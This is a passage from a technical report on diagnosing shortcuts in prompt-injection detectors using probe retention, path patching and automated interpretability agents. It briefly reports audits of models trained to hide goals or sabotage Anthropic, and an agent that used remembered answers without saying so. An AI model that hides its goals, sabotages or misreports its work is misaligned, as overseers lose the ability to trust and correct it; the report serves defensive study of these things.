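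Fomin calculated retention for the 50 features with the largest weights and called a feature a shortcut if it retained less than half of its weight. The table compares retention with a simpler check, the firing ratio, which is the share of attacks that activate a feature divided by the share of harmless texts that activate it.

| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio of 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
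| Shortcut (low retention) | 8 | 6 |
| Stable | 13 | 23 |

Six of the 14 shortcuts would pass the simpler check because they are clearly more common in attacks. One of them kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the jayavibhav dataset. This can happen when a feature is active in several datasets but one dataset supplies most of the attacks that activate it. The simpler check would also reject 13 features whose weights are stable.

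The share of the top 50 features that count as shortcuts depends heavily on the cutoff. It is 14% if a shortcut is a feature that keeps less than 30% of its weight, 28% if the cutoff is 50%, and 56% if it is 70%. In a separate comparison, reading the features at the last token of the prompt, after the markers that introduce the model's reply, raised the share from 30% to 46%. On Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44% at the 50% cutoff, but that probe used a different autoencoder and layer, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma's activations lead to more shortcuts.

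Some features with low retention are also not shortcuts. A feature that responds to instructions inside tool responses might be active only in InjecAgent, the one dataset that has them. Without InjecAgent, the penalty on large weights would push the feature's weight to zero, and its retention would be zero too, even though the feature is close to what an email assistant's detector needs. A shortcut can also have high retention, because a feature for a quirk that many attack datasets share would keep its weight whichever one the owner left out. Retention shows which features to examine first, but someone still has to compare each one with the definition of the task.

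### Removing the shortcuts hardly helps

These 14 features explain little of why the probe does so much worse on datasets it hasn't seen. When Fomin removed them, the average AUC on left-out datasets that contain both attacks and harmless texts went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on deepset and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav. Removing the 22 shortcuts found in Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 points, which is also far too little to close the gap.

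Fomin's explanation is redundancy. Suppose one feature responds to "Subject:" and another to "Body:", and the two always occur together in the LLMail attacks. Training with a penalty on large weights will give each a weight of about 1 instead of giving one a weight of 2. If the owner removes the first feature and retrains, the second takes over most of its weight and the scores barely change. With 131,072 features available, there are probably many substitutes for any 14 that the owner removes.

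The test design is probably another reason for the small effect. Fomin trains the probe without jayavibhav before testing it on that dataset, so the feature with 3% retention already has almost no weight in the probe. Removing that feature can't improve the jayavibhav result much, and can only matter on the other datasets, where the probe still relies on it.

Fomin also tried removing everything that identifies a dataset, using raw activations. This started with a classifier trained to name the dataset, like the one described earlier. Fomin found the 16 directions that its weights use most, u₁ to u₁₆, and subtracted them from every text's activations:

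h′ = h − Σ (uₖ·h)uₖ.

A probe trained on h′ was 1.75 points less accurate on unfamiliar datasets. Its accuracy should have risen if these directions carried only irrelevant information about the source. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the loss comes from taking out these particular directions.

The average hides large changes on single datasets. Recall rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. LLMail makes up nearly a tenth of the benchmark, so if the average counts every text equally, accuracy on the datasets other than these two must have fallen by almost 4 points. The fall on InjecAgent fits the earlier suspicion that the probe was catching those attacks by their layout. Someone running an email detector might welcome the gain on LLMail, but would first need to check how false alarms on Enron changed.

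The directions that identify datasets overlap with those that identify attacks. The 16 dataset directions make up 0.4% of the 4,096 dimensions but contain 9.2% of the attack probe's weight vector. Some overlap is unavoidable because so many datasets have a single label. Anything that separates LLMail from Enron also separates attacks from harmless mail, whether it is a quirk of the contest or the attack itself, and subtracting a direction removes both.

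The retention scores show that some of the probe's weights depend on one dataset, but removing the features with those weights, or the dataset directions, doesn't fix the probe. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

### Explaining a single decision

The same weights can help explain why the probe flagged a particular text. In Fomin's example, a role-play jailbreak asking about dangerous chemicals received a score of 0.896. The largest contribution, 15.89, came from a feature labeled "toxic roleplay", and smaller ones came from features for chemicals or explosives and for robot personas.

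The rest of the list is less convincing. Four of the top ten features, including "non-English/encoding" and "garbled characters", have labels that don't fit a prompt in plain English, yet they account for about 30% of the ten features' total contribution. That total is 59.7, but a score of 0.896 corresponds to log-odds of only 2.15, so the remaining features and the probe's constant must have subtracted about 57.5. None of this appears in the explanation, so such lists should also include the largest negative contributions.

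To keep dataset quirks out of these explanations, Fomin multiplies each contribution by the feature's retention:

weighted contribution = zⱼ · wⱼ · rⱼ.

The weighting multiplies each feature's contribution by its retention, so a feature that contributes 2.0 but has a retention of 3% drops to 0.06, below a stable feature that contributes 0.9. In a sample of 1,000 texts, the weighting changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of the texts. The features it moved out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those it moved in. This mostly confirms that the weighting favours features with high retention. Fomin leaves it to future work to test whether people find the new rankings more accurate or useful.

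The weighting can also hide why the probe flagged a text, which is what a diagnosis needs to find. If the probe flagged a harmless email because of its subject-and-body layout, the unweighted list would show that the layout raised the score. The weighted list would rank the layout below features that sound more like good reasons. The owner should keep the original contributions and show retention in a separate column.

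### Tracing a planted shortcut to attention heads

Another approach is to follow a known signal through a network to find the parts that use it. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted actors' names in film reviews and fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to classify the reviews as favourable or unfavourable. One actor's name appeared only in favourable reviews and another's only in unfavourable ones. Together, the two names appeared in about 0.3% of the training set. The table shows the model's accuracy on test reviews after the researchers changed only the name.

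| Name in the review | Favourable reviews | Unfavourable reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original actor | 84.1% | 69.9% |
| Actor from favourable training reviews | 96.8% | 33.4% |
| Actor from unfavourable training reviews | 54.3% | 87.4% |

The misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 33 points. To find where in the model this happened, Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching. They ran the model on a review with the planted name, then on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and stored the activations from the second run. They then ran the model on the first review again, replacing one component's output with its stored value. If the model's preference between the two labels changed a lot, that component was passing on the effect of the name.

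Three attention heads stood out, especially head 2 in layer 11. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and these three copied it from the name to the position where the model gives its answer. Further patching showed that the copied information came from earlier layers, particularly the first.

The researchers tested this account by giving the model a random name and inserting only the planted name's signal along that route. This reproduced 57% of the drop in accuracy that the planted name caused on favourable reviews, and 69% of the gain it caused on unfavourable ones. The route therefore carries more than half of the effect, and the rest travels by other routes.

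Switching off the heads that responded most to the label reduced the average drop from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names changed by less than a point. Nearly all of the remaining drop came from the actor planted in favourable reviews, whose name still lowered accuracy on unfavourable reviews by 11 points.

This worked much better than removing 14 features from Fomin's probe, probably because the shortcut was much simpler. An actor's name is in one place, and the researchers knew what it was and could swap it, whereas traces of a dataset are spread over layout, length, topic and wording. Path patching is therefore most useful once an edit has shown that the detector relies on a specific phrase. Eshuijs and colleagues tested only names and only one model family.

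Tests that remove a component or insert a signal can mislead about how a network normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a network may use a component and still do well when it is removed, because another component does the same job. They also describe a case where inserting a signal changed a model's answer through a route that the model did not normally use. A successful intervention therefore shows that a component can change the output, but doesn't show that it normally does.

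### Do sparse features make better detectors?

Studies disagree about whether splitting activations into features also improves detection. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that feature probes often beat raw probes at detecting jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text. However, the feature probes combined information from every token, while the raw probes used only the last one.

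In tests by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 datasets, the results depended on which tokens the probes could use. Feature probes that used the last token beat raw probes on only 2.2% of datasets. When the feature probes could use every token and the raw probes couldn't, the feature probes beat them on 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% after the researchers added raw probes that learn how much weight to give each token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that differences in models and data could also explain part of the disagreement with Gallifant and colleagues.

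Sparse features also did worse in the test closest to attack detection. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise harmful requests and tested them on jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Raw probes were nearly perfect. Probes on about 20 features fit the training data but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks, and adapting the autoencoder to chat data closed only about half of the gap. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) describes a newer training method that improved feature probes on unfamiliar data, but raw probes still did better.

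Fomin's results depend on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on raw activations from layer 27 had 82.3% accuracy on left-out datasets, compared with 74.5% for a probe on features from the same layer. BIPIA and LLMail account for nearly all of the difference, so the feature probe is weakest on some of the data most relevant to email. On Gemma-3-27B, the feature probe was more accurate, at 76.2% to the raw probe's 68.3%. But the raw probe had an AUC of 0.920, so its low accuracy may be largely due to a badly placed threshold. Without an AUC for the feature probe, it's hard to say which probe separates attacks better.

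For an email detector, the sensible default is to deploy the raw probe and use the features to study it.

### What an internal signal measures

An accurate probe may still detect something other than what its owner cares about. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared internal signals on 2,000 indirect injections and 1,000 harmless prompts for each of two language models. They separated the attacks the model followed from those it didn't. The table shows AUCs for two of the methods: PIShield, a linear probe on the last token, and Attention Tracker, which measures how far a model's attention moves away from the user's instruction.

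| Method | Qwen3.6, obeyed | Qwen3.6, not obeyed | Gemma-4, obeyed | Gemma-4, not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

PIShield learns to recognise that an injection is present, and it detected failed injections better than successful ones. For an assistant without other defences, it would tend to miss the attacks that do harm. Successful and failed attacks also differ in wording, so this doesn't prove that the methods track whether the assistant obeys. The comparison is still a good reason for an owner with access to the assistant's activations to report recall on successful attacks separately.

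Matched controls are as necessary for activations as for text. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to detect malicious banners in screenshots of web pages, and it had an AUC of 0.998 against clean pages. When they replaced the banners' text with gibberish, they could not show that the probe ranked the real attacks higher than the gibberish. With only 20 pairs, they can't rule out a moderate difference, but the AUC of 0.998 isn't evidence that the probe responded to the text's meaning.

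### When the internal view is worth its cost

The best reason to use sparse features is that they can reveal problems in the data that nobody has thought of. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing their probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI-written texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space.

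Kantamneni and colleagues found the same shortcut with a simpler method. They ran an ordinary raw probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, and it too gave its highest scores to punctuation. Someone who can see only an email detector's scores can do something similar by running the detector over a large collection of harmless mail and having a language model read the highest-scoring messages. This is worth trying before anything more elaborate.

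If the owner already uses a probe on a model with a published autoencoder, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the extra work is small. Retraining the probes is quick, and a language model can label the top 50 features. The owner can then test each suspicious feature by editing messages. If one seems to respond to email headers, for instance, the owner can remove the headers from harmless messages and see whether the deployed detector's score changes.

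For a fine-tuned DeBERTa detector with no published autoencoder, the owner would have to train one and check its features, which might not include the signal behind the misses. Reading errors and testing edits will usually be a better use of that effort. Looking inside makes more sense if those methods have failed to explain an important group of misses, or if the owner wants to disable a shortcut they have already confirmed.

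## Giving the investigation to an AI agent

Up to this point, a person has decided which signal to test next and when the evidence is strong enough. An AI agent can make those decisions too. It proposes a signal, writes test inputs, runs the detector on them and uses the scores to choose its next experiment, so it can follow up a surprising result within minutes. The weakness is that the same model both proposes an explanation and judges whether the results support it.

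### Early agents

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an early test of such agents, gave language models more than 2,000 small functions whose rules the researchers knew. An agent could run a function on any input and had to describe its rule. One function scored how closely a word was related to road transport. GPT-4 tried a few random words and got scores of 0.98 for *car* but almost zero for *cat* and *house*. It then tried other vehicles, found that *bus* scored high and *boat* low, and correctly described the function as responding to ground transport.

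GPT-4 was the best of the agents but failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It could miss exceptions that affected only a small part of the inputs. It also tended to start with common words such as *apple* and *dog*, which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders. On functions that respond to a topic, its success rate was 56% when it chose every input itself and 89% when it began with ten supplied words, two of them related to the topic. Guessing would give about 33%. An agent should therefore see some inputs that already get high scores before it invents its own.

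*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to image models. The paper's agent, MAIA, ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. It could retrieve the 15 real images that most strongly activated a neuron, generate and edit images, and keep a log. To limit confirmation bias, it could have a fresh copy of GPT-4V, without access to the earlier experiments, describe what a set of images had in common. On artificial neurons with known rules, people preferred MAIA's descriptions to human experts' descriptions 53% of the time, and to those of MILAN, a method that only describes the images that most strongly activate a neuron, 73% of the time.

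MAIA could also recognise shortcuts. The researchers tested it on a dog-breed classifier trained on photos that paired each breed with one kind of background. From 50 informative neurons, MAIA picked 22 that it judged to respond to the breed whatever the background. A classifier using only those 22 was 83.7% accurate on photos with different pairings, compared with 77.9% for one using all 50 and 70.5% for one using 22 random neurons. But the researchers found that MAIA still needed supervision, because it sometimes looked for evidence that supported its first hypothesis or drew conclusions from very few images.

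### An agent that tests its own conclusion

To deal with this, SAIA, the agent from Li and colleagues that found CLIP recognising teachers by their classrooms, has an added step in which it must use its conclusion to predict the scores of new images. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, and had much the same tools as MAIA.

In one example from Li and colleagues, the classifier recognises suits. SAIA looked at the highest-scoring photos and then tested two ideas. Images of black suits scored between 0.22 and 0.75, and images of suits in corporate settings scored between 0.39 and 0.83. SAIA concluded that the classifier relies on corporate settings.

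A separate language model then wrote descriptions of ten images that should score high if this was true, and ten that should score low. All twenty included a suit, but only the first ten had a corporate setting. An image generator produced the pictures and the classifier scored them. Some of the corporate images scored low and some of the others scored high, so SAIA ran more tests. It tried different camera angles, then compared men and women, and concluded that the classifier relies on a man wearing the suit. In the next check, the example images predicted to score high got 0.65 to 0.75, and those predicted to score low got 0.17 to 0.27. SAIA accepted this explanation and stopped.

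When a check fails, SAIA receives all twenty images with their scores, along with ten high-scoring real photos. The instructions present the failed conclusion as the proposal of "a fellow scientist", which may make it easier to reject. SAIA can run up to ten rounds of testing and checking, for about $3 in total, but it usually stops after two to four. If no explanation passes, it returns the one that predicted the scores best.

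### Classifiers with planted reliances

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on their 130 classifiers with planted reliances, each of which combines two existing models. One gives a score O(x) for an object in image x, such as a bird, and the other checks for an attribute, such as a beach. If the bird is present, the combined classifier returns

C(x) = O(x) with a beach, and C(x) = (1 − α) · O(x) without one.

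The number α sets how strong the reliance is. With α = 0.9, a bird that would score 0.89 on a beach scores 0.089 anywhere else. A detector's owner could build the same kind of test for text by having a program lower the detector's score whenever an email lacks a chosen property.

Li and colleagues measured the quality of an explanation by its predictiveness score. They generated ten images that should score high if the explanation was right and ten that should score low, then used a threshold to label each actual score high or low. The predictiveness score is the share of the 20 predictions that were right. An explanation unrelated to the classifier's behaviour would get about 0.5.

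SAIA's average score rose over successive rounds and ended higher than the scores of three alternatives. The first was a MAIA-style agent with the same tools and language model but no self-check. The second was a MILAN-style method that uses only the top images. The third ran ten MAIA-style agents and kept the explanation with the highest predictiveness score, so having more attempts doesn't fully explain SAIA's lead.

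The predictiveness score works almost exactly like the check SAIA uses to revise its conclusions, so a second measure is useful. GPT-4 compared pairs of explanations with the true one and preferred SAIA's 59% to 62% of the time, depending on the alternative. If the explanations were equally good, the figure would be 50%, so the self-check seems to have improved SAIA's explanations modestly.

Those percentages are for α = 0.9, a reliance so strong that the classifier usually fails without the attribute. SAIA did worse at α = 0.5, and the main experiments didn't include anything weaker. The planted attributes are also single, nameable things. A trained detector's reliance on traces of its source datasets may be much harder to find.

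SAIA's explanations were less accurate when a classifier relied on something that runs against stereotypes, such as a tie detector that responds more strongly to ties worn by women. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's expectations limit which explanations it considers. An agent studying an attack detector would probably consider the word *ignore* early on but take longer to consider how an email's signature is formatted.

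Faulty tools were less of a problem. When the researchers made the image generator return unrelated pictures for half of the calls, SAIA noticed in 80% of those cases and either changed its approach or disregarded the pictures.

### Why an agent misses the second cause

Ten more classifiers each relied on two attributes. Five gave high scores only if both were present, and the other five did so if either was. The table shows how often each agent found the attributes.

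| Classifier needs | Agent | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attributes | SAIA | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Both attributes | Without self-check | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Either attribute | SAIA | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Either attribute | Without self-check | 0% | 40% | 60% |

Each row covers only five classifiers, but SAIA's self-check is clearly better suited to classifiers that require two attributes at once than to the other case. Suppose a classifier gives high scores only to benches that are wooden and on a beach, and the agent concludes that it relies on wood. When the agent tests this conclusion, many wooden benches will score low, contrary to its predictions, and it will go back to look for what is missing.

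If either wood or a beach is enough for a high score, the same conclusion still passes the test. All ten wooden benches score high, and the ten others, perhaps metal benches in parks and streets, score low unless one happens to be on a beach. Even then, 19 of the 20 predictions are right, so the agent has no reason to continue. To find the second cause, it has to search again for high-scoring images, this time only among those without wood.

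In three of its four failures on these classifiers, SAIA found neither attribute. Li and colleagues think the poor results are probably due to SAIA stopping after its first discovery, but that fits only the other failure. Their appendix has a better explanation for the three: SAIA sometimes settled on something that occurs together with the real attributes. For the bench classifier, it reported a preference for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so the description predicts many scores correctly without naming either cause.

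### What SAIA found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues also ran SAIA on two widely used models with no planted reliances. SAIA reported that CLIP relies on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also reported that a version of YOLOv8 trained to detect objects for self-driving cars relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians and favours cyclists seen from behind or at an angle. The researchers then checked these explanations on real photos. The table shows average scores with and without the reported attribute.

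| Concept | Generated images, with / without | Real photos, with / without |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Wine glass (CLIP) | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| Cyclist (YOLOv8) | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The differences are all in the predicted direction, but their size changes a lot. For wine glasses, the gap nearly disappears on real photos, while for cyclists it grows from 0.03 to 0.15. The real photos aren't matched pairs, so other differences could contribute. For example, a pedestrian away from a crosswalk may also be further from the camera. Controlled edits of the real photos would be a better test of whether the crosswalk matters.

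### Agents that audit other models

The largest body of evidence on agents searching for planted causes comes from audits of language models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three such agents. The first investigated a language model that researchers had trained to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals. Under realistic conditions it found the goal in 13% of attempts, and it often failed because it became fixed on an early idea. When many copies worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

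The second agent received a description of a behaviour and had to build a test for it. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent searched for problems without any description and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to read the many suspicious conversations it collected. These tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the results suggest agents are much better at testing a suspicion than at finding an unknown cause. Anthropic had used the hidden-goal model while developing the first agent, so that agent might score lower than 13% and 42% on a new case.

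More recent audits also include harmless models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, although the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they did. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models with planted behaviours that the models don't admit to when asked. A detector can't hide anything on purpose, which should make it easier to investigate. But it returns only a number, while a language model may reveal its goal in conversation.

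A closer comparison is *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a blinded test in which a language model audited medical prediction models with planted flaws. The language model also proposed unexpected relationships in the patients' data. Only about one in nine held in later patients, roughly twice the rate for random pairs, and the language model's confidence only weakly predicted which would hold. Checking the proposals against the training data beforehand raised the rate to a third. A simple regression scan did about as well after the same check, and it had found nearly all the same relationships. These results concern facts about patients, not what the prediction models rely on, and they come from one language model and one dataset. The study recommends that a program check each proposal on the audited model before a person reads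 it, which seems sensible for detectors too.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tests text classifiers for backdoors, which are planted triggers that change the label. It uses a fixed procedure rather than an agent to check whether the classifier's written explanation still fits the input. One query is often enough, but the method only works on classifiers that explain their decisions, such as a language model judge.

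### How well current models choose experiments

The agents in FIND, MAIA and SAIA used models from 2023 and 2024, which were much worse at research than today's. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models choose experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. A model's score is the computing time the best human expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. GPT-4 scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A current model would therefore probably do much better than SAIA did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but these figures can't be used to work out how much better.

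Jaffe and Sherburn also found that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time. An agent with these habits could easily mistake a chance difference between two small groups of emails for a sign that the detector relies on the feature being tested.

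The tasks in TasteVal also come with a clear score to improve. In versions of four tasks where the researchers withheld the scoring method, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the fall could be due to chance. An agent can get a detector's scores immediately, but they don't show directly whether an explanation is right. SAIA's self-check helps by turning each explanation into predictions that could prove wrong.

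Models also seem weaker at judging research plans than at running experiments. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. This measures agreement with researchers' preferences, and the proposals they prefer may not lead to better results. Still, it is a reason for the owner to choose the question and leave the individual experiments to the agent.

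### Adapting the loop to an email detector

Li and colleagues tested SAIA only on images, so using it on an email detector is a proposal. Each of SAIA's tools has a natural equivalent for email.

| SAIA's tool | Equivalent for an email detector |
|---|---|
| Score an image | Score a text |
| Retrieve the highest-scoring images | Retrieve the highest-scoring harmless emails, or the attacks in the test set that the detector missed |
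| Generate an image | Write a harmless email in the company's style |
| Edit an image | Remove or add one signal, and make a control edit |
| Describe what images have in common | Ask a fresh model what a set of emails has in common, without telling it the current explanation |
| Log the results | Save every text, prediction and score |

With text, a program can often confirm that an edit removed the right thing, which is a big advantage. The scores may be harder to work with. Many detectors give nearly every input a score close to 0 or 1, where an edit with a large effect can barely change the score. The agent should also look at the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score. A rise from 0.001 to 0.005 looks negligible but increases the log-odds by 1.6.

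The agent will read real attacks, which are instructions written for AI assistants, so it should work on copies of the mail, with no way to send messages or reach other company systems.

Before each experiment, the agent logs what it expects to happen. Otherwise it can easily reinterpret a failed test as support for its explanation. The log should also keep abandoned explanations, since one of them may be a second cause. If the tests can't tell two explanations apart, the agent should report both, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent does.

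Limiting the number of rounds gives the agent fewer chances to find a wrong explanation that fits by luck. *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a MAIA-style agent to label visual concepts, tells the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. An explanation unrelated to the scores has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20 predictions right, but if the agent tests one such explanation in each of ten rounds, the chance that at least one does this well is 19%. Requiring 17 correct predictions reduces this to about 1%.

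Each check needs new emails, written by a model that is given the explanation but not the earlier results. Even then, 20 emails are too few to judge the explanation conclusively. If 18 of the 20 predictions are right, the 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from 70% to 97%. The owner should set aside a few hundred emails that the agent can't access and use them for a final test.

The agent can stop when an explanation passes a fresh check, a controlled edit confirms it, and a search of inputs without the signal finds no other large group of errors. If the budget runs out first, the agent should report that the errors remain unexplained. SAIA instead returns its best guess, which the classifier's owner could mistake for a finding.

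### An investigation in which the first explanation fails

In this invented case, the detector flags 6% of harmless emails from suppliers (300 of 5,000) and 1% of other harmless mail. The owner asks an agent to find out why the rates differ.

The agent retrieves the 15 highest-scoring supplier emails and notices that 11 mention a password or a login. It removes these mentions from six emails, and the average score falls from 0.74 to 0.66. It concludes that the detector relies on words about passwords.

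A fresh model writes ten harmless supplier emails that mention passwords and ten that don't. The agent predicts that the first ten will score above 0.5 and the others below.

| | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a password | 5 | 5 |
| Does not mention one | 4 | 6 |

Only 11 of the 20 predictions are right, about what guessing would give. The agent then sets aside its first explanation and sorts the emails by score. Eight of the nine high-scoring emails contain numbered steps, compared with one of the 11 low-scoring ones. If the classifier is detecting numbered steps, that would also explain the first mistake, because suppliers who write about passwords often give numbered instructions for logging in.

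To test the new explanation, the agent takes 40 real supplier emails with numbered steps and rewrites each in two ways. One version turns the steps into an ordinary paragraph. The other, a control, has about as much rewriting but keeps the numbers. The originals average 0.71, the control versions 0.67 and the versions without numbers 0.30. The estimated effect of the numbering is the difference between the last two, 0.37. On 20 freshly written emails, 18 of the new predictions are right.

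The agent then looks for a second cause by counting false alarms in the full set.

| | Emails | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| With numbered steps | 300 | 247 | 82% |
| Without numbered steps | 4,700 | 53 | 1.1% |

Supplier emails without numbered steps are flagged about as often as other mail, so there is no sign of another large cause specific to suppliers. The agent reads the remaining 53, finds nothing that most of them share, and lists them in its report as unexplained.

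## Checking the AI's diagnosis

An AI investigator can give a convincing but wrong account of a detector. It may repeat what it has read about similar detectors, guess from how the data looks, or rely on edits that didn't work as intended. The owner therefore has to test the investigator as well as the detector.

### An agent that seemed to match the experts

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could work out what components of several language models do. Experts had already identified these components and described their roles in six simple tasks. In one task, the model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply Mary's name. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (2025), studied one component at a time, making about 14 tool calls for each, and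 wrote a description. OpenAI's GPT-5 then matched each description to one of the published ones.

The agent looked competitive with the experts, although it rarely matched them perfectly. But a much simpler system, which gave the same language model a fixed set of experimental results and asked for a description in a single pass, did about as well. The agent's extra experiments made no clear difference to its answers. Haklay and colleagues still count the agent's ability to test and refine ideas as an advantage, but comparing final answers can't measure it. An owner paying for an agent should run a single-pass system on the same cases to see whether the agent finds more.

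Claude could have matched some of the published findings without running experiments. When Haklay and colleagues asked it what it knew about the Mary-and-John task, it listed the components and their roles from memory. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the investigation, and most of its descriptions used different terms from the original paper. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered parts of the answer. On another task, tracking objects in boxes, Claude said it didn't know the published result but guessed a similar mechanism from one example.

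The answers for a third task, comparing years, were even easier to guess. The experts had sorted its components into two groups, one that reads the first year and one that compares numbers. The first group contains only attention heads, and the second contains only MLPs, another kind of component. The agent is told which kind of component it is studying, so it could pick the right group from that alone.

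The published answers were sometimes doubtful too. One study had described an attention head as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but Haklay and colleagues found that the previous word or fragment received the most attention in only 42% of 150 texts. In the box task, the experts had described 40 heads as fetching the correct object, but for 28 of them, the correct object received the most attention in fewer than half of 500 examples. An agent that described these heads accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the published answers.

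### Separating memory from evidence

Asking for the answer without any experiments shows what a model already knows or can guess, but not whether it used that knowledge. To test this, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results by a growing amount. If r is a real result and r′ is the same result with its values shuffled, the system received

(1 − α) · r + α · r′.

With α = 0 the results are intact, and with α = 1 they are fully shuffled. A system working from memory should do about equally well at every value of α. On the Mary-and-John task, both systems got much worse once α rose above 0.7, so memory can't explain all of their success. They hardly got worse at lower values, where they could have either remembered the answer or recovered it from the damaged results. If a real result gives the right name a probability of 0.9, the name still has at least 0.45 at α = 0.5, and a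 pattern that repeats across ten prompts will stand out from noise that falls somewhere different each time.

Both tests work for a detector. The owner first asks the investigator what an attack detector probably relies on, without giving it any scores. The owner then gives it real emails with their scores shuffled. If the investigator still reports that the detector relies on the word *ignore*, it didn't get that conclusion from the scores. Hiding the detector's name also helps, since a current model may have read about the weaknesses of ProtectAI's or Meta's detectors.

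Memory also affects what UNMASK's results show. Ravuru and Srivastava cite its rediscovery of the word-overlap and negation shortcuts in sentence pairs as a strength of the method. Researchers had described both by 2019, so GPT-4o could have learned about them in training. The statistics and edits still confirm that BERT relies on these shortcuts, but the rediscovery is weak evidence that GPT-4o would find one nobody has written about. Repeating the search with another language model doesn't help much if that model was trained on the same papers.

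### Judging an explanation by the model's behaviour

Haklay and colleagues also propose an evaluation that needs no expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They measured the change for every pair of heads and used it as a distance. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. For one head, the silhouette score is

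s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. On the Mary-and-John task, random groupings averaged −0.28, the agent's 0.03 and the experts' 0.21.

On four of the five tasks Haklay and colleagues tested this way, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts, but on the fifth the correlation was close to zero. The measure also doesn't assess the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads correctly and be wrong about what they do. The researchers present the measure as a proof of concept.

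Suppose the investigator reports that an email detector responds to sentences addressed to the assistant. If the report is correct, replacing a harmless sentence of this kind with another should barely change the score, while replacing it with a sentence addressed to a colleague should lower it.

### What the sentiment control shows

Ravuru and Srivastava expected UNMASK to confirm nothing on the film reviews mentioned earlier. It could test five patterns in one collection, SST-2, and eight in the other, IMDB, and it did not confirm that BERT relied on any of them. Editing out the words of praise or criticism changed BERT's predicted probability by an average of only 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 on IMDB.

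They conclude that the verification works, but they give two conflicting explanations. One is that words of praise predict the label because the task measures praise. The other is that the classifier has learned to ignore these words. If the task measures praise, a good classifier should respond to a word like *superb*, and a test for reliance should detect that response, whether or not the reliance is a shortcut.

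The edits could have caused the null result, because neither of UNMASK's checks would catch a synonym that GPT-4o added against its instructions. For example, one IMDB pattern covers *superb*, *excellent* and *wonderful*. Changing "a superb film" to "a magnificent film" would pass both checks, and a classifier that responds to praise would give the two versions nearly the same score.

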